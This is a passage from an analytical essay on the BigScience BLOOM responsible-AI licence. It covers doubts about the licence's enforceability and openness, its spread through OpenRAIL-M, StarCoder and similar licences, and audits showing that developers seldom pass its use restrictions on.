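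The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* had addressed some of this before Mitchell wrote. It leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when unenforced, because a licensor could always enforce them. Contractor and colleagues add that large organisations review licences carefully and tend to comply to avoid litigation. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can work well. But the deterrence argument does not settle who may sue, and a threat is less credible if nobody knows who can carry it out. Deterrence also works best on people who read licences and have something to lose, so the BLOOM licence would probably discourage a cautious hospital more than an anonymous harasser.

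Some restrictions are unclear or too broad. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion yjernite opened on Hugging Face, a researcher with the username murawaki objected to the clause on machine-generated text. The researcher works on linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text and could help people evade censorship. The method fails if the text carries a notice that a machine wrote it, so the clause would forbid using a language model for this purpose. In its reply, BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point, but did not defend the clause.

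This objection is strong because the disclosure clause, unlike the restrictions on false and personal information, applies even where there is no harmful purpose or potential for harm. The ban on breaking any applicable law has a similar problem, since on its face it includes censorship laws. BigScience could have limited the disclosure clause to deception that harms someone, but the clause would then have overlapped with those on falsehoods and impersonation.

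### Doubts about enforceability

Clearer wording would not help if the licence had no legal force. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many such licences are probably unenforceable under United States law. A licence normally permits, on certain conditions, copying that would otherwise infringe copyright, but nobody needs that permission if no one owns a copyright in the weights.

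They give two reasons for thinking that copyright does not protect weights. The first is that copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. The second is that, even if the developers' involvement satisfied that requirement, weights are probably functional. They are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures. The BLOOM licence is vulnerable to this argument because it consists largely of a copyright grant and defines the licensor first as "the copyright owner".

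A licensor could still claim breach of contract. But Henderson and Lemley note that some American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying allowed by copyright law. A contract also binds only the people who enter into it. If one person posts text generated by BLOOM and a stranger trains a similar model on it, the licence counts the new model as a derivative, but the stranger never agreed to the licence. Courts may therefore refuse to enforce the licence against some models that it defines as derivatives.

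Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by late 2024, despite clear cases of misuse. For example, people had used openly released image models to make sexual images of others without their consent, but San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, brought the lawsuit that Henderson and Lemley describe. They cite earlier works that also questioned whether such terms are enforceable, including the lawyer Kate Downing's *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible* (2023).

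One reply is that American and German courts have enforced open-source licences through copyright, as Pistilli and colleagues point out. These decisions show that courts take free public licences seriously, but they concerned software code, which copyright clearly protects, so they do not resolve the doubt about weights. Pistilli and colleagues also stress that the law varies by country, which is a better reply. Henderson and Lemley's argument is about American law, while BigScience trained BLOOM in France and its licence does not specify which country's law applies. A court outside the United States might reach a different conclusion, but this uncertainty also makes a lawsuit riskier for any volunteer.

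Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid. The medical service's patients would then not have to depend on BigScience's contributors to act. Contractor and colleagues do not really disagree, since they offered licences as a complement to legislation, which tends to lag behind technology. This was a fair argument in May 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, but it weakens each time a legislature turns a restriction into law.

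### Whether a restricted licence can be open

The last objection would apply even to a clear and enforceable licence. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to decide which licences count as open source, prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that forbids medical advice does not qualify. The RAIL Initiative acknowledges that its licences are not open source, but still calls them "open" because people can reuse, modify and sell the models for any purpose the licences do not forbid. It also warns that nobody can release a derivative of such a model under an open-source licence, because the restrictions must remain attached.

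The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, goes further. In April 2026 its licensing and compliance manager published a post condemning RAILs, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. According to the summary that wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, any software licence that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical".

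RAILs are nonfree by the foundation's definition, but that alone doesn't make them unethical. To conclude that they are, one must also assume that the freedom to use software for any purpose always outweighs the harm a restriction might prevent. This assumption conflicts with BigScience's value pluralism, because openness is only one of several basic values in the charter. Some public bodies also favour a compromise. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licences forbid unethical uses.

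A more practical version of the objection is harder to answer. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* asks whether giving up the most permissive licences is worth it, and cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are not effective. If Weitzmann is right, the BLOOM licence gave up some openness for very little responsibility, which would be a bad trade by the charter's own standards. The licence has definite drawbacks, such as incompatibility with open-source licences and the burden on the steganography researcher. Its main benefit is deterrence, which is hard to measure because people who decide against a forbidden use rarely tell anyone.

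## What later licences and open AI projects took from BigScience

Many developers reused or adapted the BLOOM licence, but far fewer seem to have imitated the charter. The evidence of influence is strongest where people who worked on a later document have said that it came from a BigScience text. Other documents share distinctive wording with BigScience's. The rest only resemble BigScience's texts, which is weak evidence because developers with the same worries can reach similar answers independently.

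### From BLOOM to Stable Diffusion and StarCoder

After BLOOM came out, people kept asking the RAIL Initiative whether they could redistribute the model and its derivatives. They could, but the name "RAIL" did not make this clear. Meta had also released two models, OPT-175B and SEER, under licences that had similar use restrictions but allowed only research. In August 2022 the initiative therefore proposed the name "OpenRAIL" for licences that combine use restrictions with free access and redistribution. With BigScience, it published BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a version of the BLOOM licence for any AI model (the "M" stands for "model").

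The drafters made no critical changes to the terms. They widened the licence beyond the BLOOM models and added the phrase "information and/or content" so that the restrictions would also suit models that produce images. The RAIL Initiative links these restrictions to the charter, describing the forbidden uses as going against "BigScience's values informed by its Ethical Charter". A developer could now adopt the restrictions by choosing a licence, without agreeing to the charter or reading it.

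Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, was released under a licence called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. According to the RAIL Initiative, this licence and BigScience OpenRAIL-M were both adapted from the BLOOM licence. Stable Diffusion probably did more than BLOOM to make such licences common. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found that text-to-image models were the most common type to carry use restrictions, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion. They also interviewed four developers who had released work under such licences. One said that licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it did not have, which helps explain the appeal of a ready-made licence.

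BigCode, a project to build language models that write computer code, has the best-documented link to BigScience. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow took inspiration from BigScience and proposed a joint project to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. In May 2023 BigCode released its main model, StarCoder, under the BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence.

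The OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) names BigScience OpenRAIL-M as the BigCode licence's predecessor and explains two changes. Under the earlier licence, a company that built a product on the model had to copy the restrictions into its contracts, where they might fit badly with its existing terms. BigCode tested some of the clauses against commercial contracts, then allowed distributors to use either the same restrictions or similar ones in their own wording. The second change requires anyone who passes on the model to include its model card, and anyone who passes on a modified version to supply a card of similar or better quality. BigCode also added a restriction on generating malware, which is relevant to a code model.

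The flexible wording probably makes the licence easier for companies to accept. It also means that a company and BigCode could disagree about whether a reworded restriction is similar enough to the original.

### Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek

Large companies also began to publish weights with use restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 is a RAIL by the RAIL Initiative's definition, but not an OpenRAIL, because it also has conditions unrelated to harmful use. For example, McDuff and colleagues note that it sets extra licensing requirements once a model has more than 700 million monthly users.

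A licence can meet this definition without taking anything from BigScience. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* compares the clauses of several licences by counting the two-word sequences they share, and finds that most overlap by at least 10 percent with at least one other. In one of its examples, BigScience OpenRAIL-M forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's policy forbids them to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse or bullying. The two clauses cover similar conduct in almost entirely different words. This example shows only that Llama's policy resembles the BigScience licence, and a ban on harassment is an obvious thing for any company to include.

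The case for Gemma, Google's family of open models, is stronger. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, requires distributors to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their agreements and to give recipients a copy of the terms. The BLOOM licence imposes the same two duties and also uses the phrase "enforceable provision", in the passage that makes it a RAIL. But Google's lawyers could have taken the phrase from any RAIL or simply used familiar legal language. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released its V2 and V3 models with use restrictions, but that alone is only a resemblance.

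Two of these three companies have since moved to permissive licences. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for its R1 model. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new Gemma models would use Apache 2.0, and praised its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Meta had not followed by 2025, when *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues) described Llama's licence as restrictive. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a RAIL to an open-source licence and then back.

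Google's reason for dropping its custom licence is a serious criticism of RAILs. A company's lawyers already know Apache 2.0, but they have to interpret each new list of restrictions. BigCode responded to this problem by making the restrictions more flexible.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model from Switzerland. The developers release its weights under Apache 2.0, but people must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from Hugging Face. Apache 2.0 does not require them to pass the policy on to others, so this compromise gives up the defining feature of a RAIL in return for a licence that people understand.

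### How many models use these licences

Several studies have counted the models on Hugging Face's public platform that carry use restrictions. Their categories differ, so the last column of this table matters as much as the numbers.

| Date | Models | Share of licensed models | Licences counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% | RAILs |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% | RAILs |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% | RAILs, without Llama 2 |
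| January 2024 | 45,266 | 26.0% | RAILs and Llama 2 |
| April 2025 | 114,797 | 19.0% | Licences written for machine learning |
| May 2025 | Roughly 78,000 | 12.1% | All licences with use restrictions |

The figures up to January 2024 come from McDuff and colleagues, who counted Llama 2 separately. Those for May 2025 come from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, which does not distinguish RAILs from other licences with use restrictions. This makes 26.0 percent a fairer starting point for comparison than 24.0 percent.

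On that comparison, the number of models with these licences rose by about 70 percent, but their share of all licensed models fell by more than half. The share fell because the total grew faster, from 174,163 to almost 650,000, and most of the added models had other licences. Some of the growth in restricted models may have come from Llama and Gemma rather than BigScience's descendants.

For April 2025, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports some 36,000 more models with machine-learning licences than the May study found with use restrictions, though the two studies covered about the same number of licensed models. The gap probably reflects how the researchers classified unusual or newer licences. Both figures imply that the share of these models has fallen while their number has grown, but the growth since January 2024 could be anywhere from 70 to 150 percent.

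Counting models also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as BLOOM. When McDuff and colleagues measured downloads instead, RAILs fell from second to fourth among licence types, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

There seems to be no comparable overall share for 2026. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports that OpenRAIL licences are most common on text models and multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. It also finds that over a third of the items it examined have no declared licence.

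Some developers want the restrictions without the openness. In March 2024 RAIL researchers launched an online tool that lets users build a licence from a menu of clauses, and by May 2025 they had made 308. The most common type allowed research use only. BigScience had considered a similar limit for BLOOM, a ban on commercial use, but rejected it.

### Whether developers pass the terms on

A RAIL works only if each developer passes its terms to the next. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues tested whether developers do this by following models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They chose 9,112 popular models out of 1.6 million and searched Python code for their names. After analysing the code, they kept the about 140,000 projects that loaded one of the models and scanned each project for licences.

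Applications kept a machine-learning licence in only 0.4 percent of the links from models to applications. Under the researchers' rules for licence compatibility, 35.5 percent of all links violated the model's licence, mostly by replacing restrictive terms with permissive ones. Changes from a machine-learning licence to a permissive one accounted for 84.9 percent of the violations.

These results may overstate the number of real breaches. The search was for code that loads a model by name, which a project can do without containing or distributing the weights. Since the BLOOM licence's restrictions do not extend to source code, a programmer could reasonably put an MIT licence on a short program that downloads BLOOM. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules used to judge whether licences are compatible. The same method gave a rate of 3.2 percent with a European Union compatibility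 table that largely omits machine-learning licences.

A second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licences were kept in 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. The increase from 0.4 percent is not evidence of improvement, because this audit covered only models that declare their training data, and the 4.2 percent figure excludes chains in which any item had no known licence.

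The second audit also provides the most direct evidence about a descendant of the BLOOM licence, the one that covers StarCoder. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's licence label. BigCode lets distributors put the restrictions in their own words, which a search for labels would miss, so a few of these applications might still comply, but it is hard to believe that most do.

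Developers are careless with permissive licences too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8 percent of the models labelled with a common permissive licence lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent of applications preserved the notice. Switching from a RAIL to Apache 2.0 would therefore not make developers better at passing terms on, though their omissions would matter less. A missing notice deprives the author of credit and leaves users unsure of their legal position, but if the RAIL is missing, the next user may never learn which uses it forbids.

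A model's licence usually stays the same when developers turn it into another model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 320,065 links between a model and its derivative and found that the licence changed in 14.98 percent of them. The changes usually ran from Gemma, Llama and some OpenRAIL licences towards permissive ones or towards licences like the GPL. However, the label "openrail" comes near the end of the sequence that best fits the changes, which suggests that some developers add restrictions to models that began without them.

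Laufer and colleagues think people are drawn to openness more than they fear enforcement. If they are right, this weakens the argument that RAILs deter people even without enforcement, at least for the duty to pass on the licence terms. The restrictions could still deter some harmful uses.

None of these audits measures harmful use. A hobbyist who builds StarCoder into a program with an MIT licence may never do anything that StarCoder's licence forbids. Keeping the restrictions attached to a model also doesn't stop a harasser from downloading it and ignoring them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* describes tools for detecting forbidden uses as "severely lacking". It suggests public systems for reporting violations, and watermarks and other technical marks to help trace a model or its output.

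*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that RAILs can express ethical commitments but cannot govern later harms on their own. This seems right, and the audits give another reason, since many users never receive the terms.

### Which projects wrote a charter

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, distinguishes governing a shared resource from producing it. BigScience had a document for each, a licence for the model and a charter for the volunteers, and later projects were much more likely to borrow the licence than the charter.

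BigCode borrowed BigScience's licence and much of its organisation. It openly invited researchers to join, divided them into working groups and had 675 participants by May 2023. The governance card by Hughes and colleagues mentions a code of conduct but no ethical charter. A steering committee settled disagreements as a last resort, whereas BigScience had aimed for consensus.

The card's three social concerns are consent, privacy and software security. Consent and privacy are closer to the separate list from BigScience's data groups than to the charter's nine values. BigCode put consent into practice with a tool that shows programmers whether its training data includes their code and lets them ask for its removal. Forty-four people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder. BigCode also published an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, so it acted on some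 of the charter's commitments without restating them.

The charter most similar to BigScience's is the one that Hugging Face's multimodal research group published on 19 May 2022, the date on the BLOOM licence. Both charters divide openness into process and results, define accessibility as explaining research to people outside the field, and list nearly the same grounds of discrimination. These similarities suggest that the drafters had a text or an author in common, but the group's charter does not mention BigScience, so the link is inferred from the wording. The group's charter leaves out the philosophical parts of BigScience's, namely the division into intrinsic and extrinsic values and the ideal of harmony, and adds commitments to self-criticism and to giving credit.

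Linåker and colleagues compared 14 open language model projects, based on interviews with 17 developers. They class BigScience as a grassroots project with a company sponsor, in which Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. BigScience's influence spread partly through people who took code and techniques from the workshop to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Cohere's non-profit arm later ran Aya, a multilingual project with over 3,000 contributors. Aya's organisation resembles that of BigScience, but the interviews do not show that one copied the other.

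A developer from the non-profit research group EleutherAI drew a negative lesson from BigScience, recalling in an interview that it "was done by committee", which the developer considered an inefficient way to run research. EleutherAI keeps central control of its most widely used software and lets volunteers organise other projects themselves. The interview does not show that EleutherAI chose this structure because of BigScience.

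Linåker and colleagues were struck that responsible AI practices and safety, apart from copyright and data licensing, were "largely absent" from their findings. They asked about collaboration, so the absence is weak evidence that the developers ignored the subject. But a charter in regular use would probably have come up in a conversation about project governance.

The same researchers admire how BigScience organised its volunteers but recommend against its kind of licence. They advise universities to choose licences that let people use, study, modify and share a model freely, which rules out RAILs. The French agency PEReN, by contrast, prefers licences like BLOOM's, though nothing indicates that this preference came from BigScience.

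The licence may have spread further than the charter because it is easier to reuse. A developer working alone can attach OpenRAIL-M to a model in a few minutes. BigScience's charter recorded what one group had agreed on over months of discussion, and a project that copied the text would get the list of values without that agreement.
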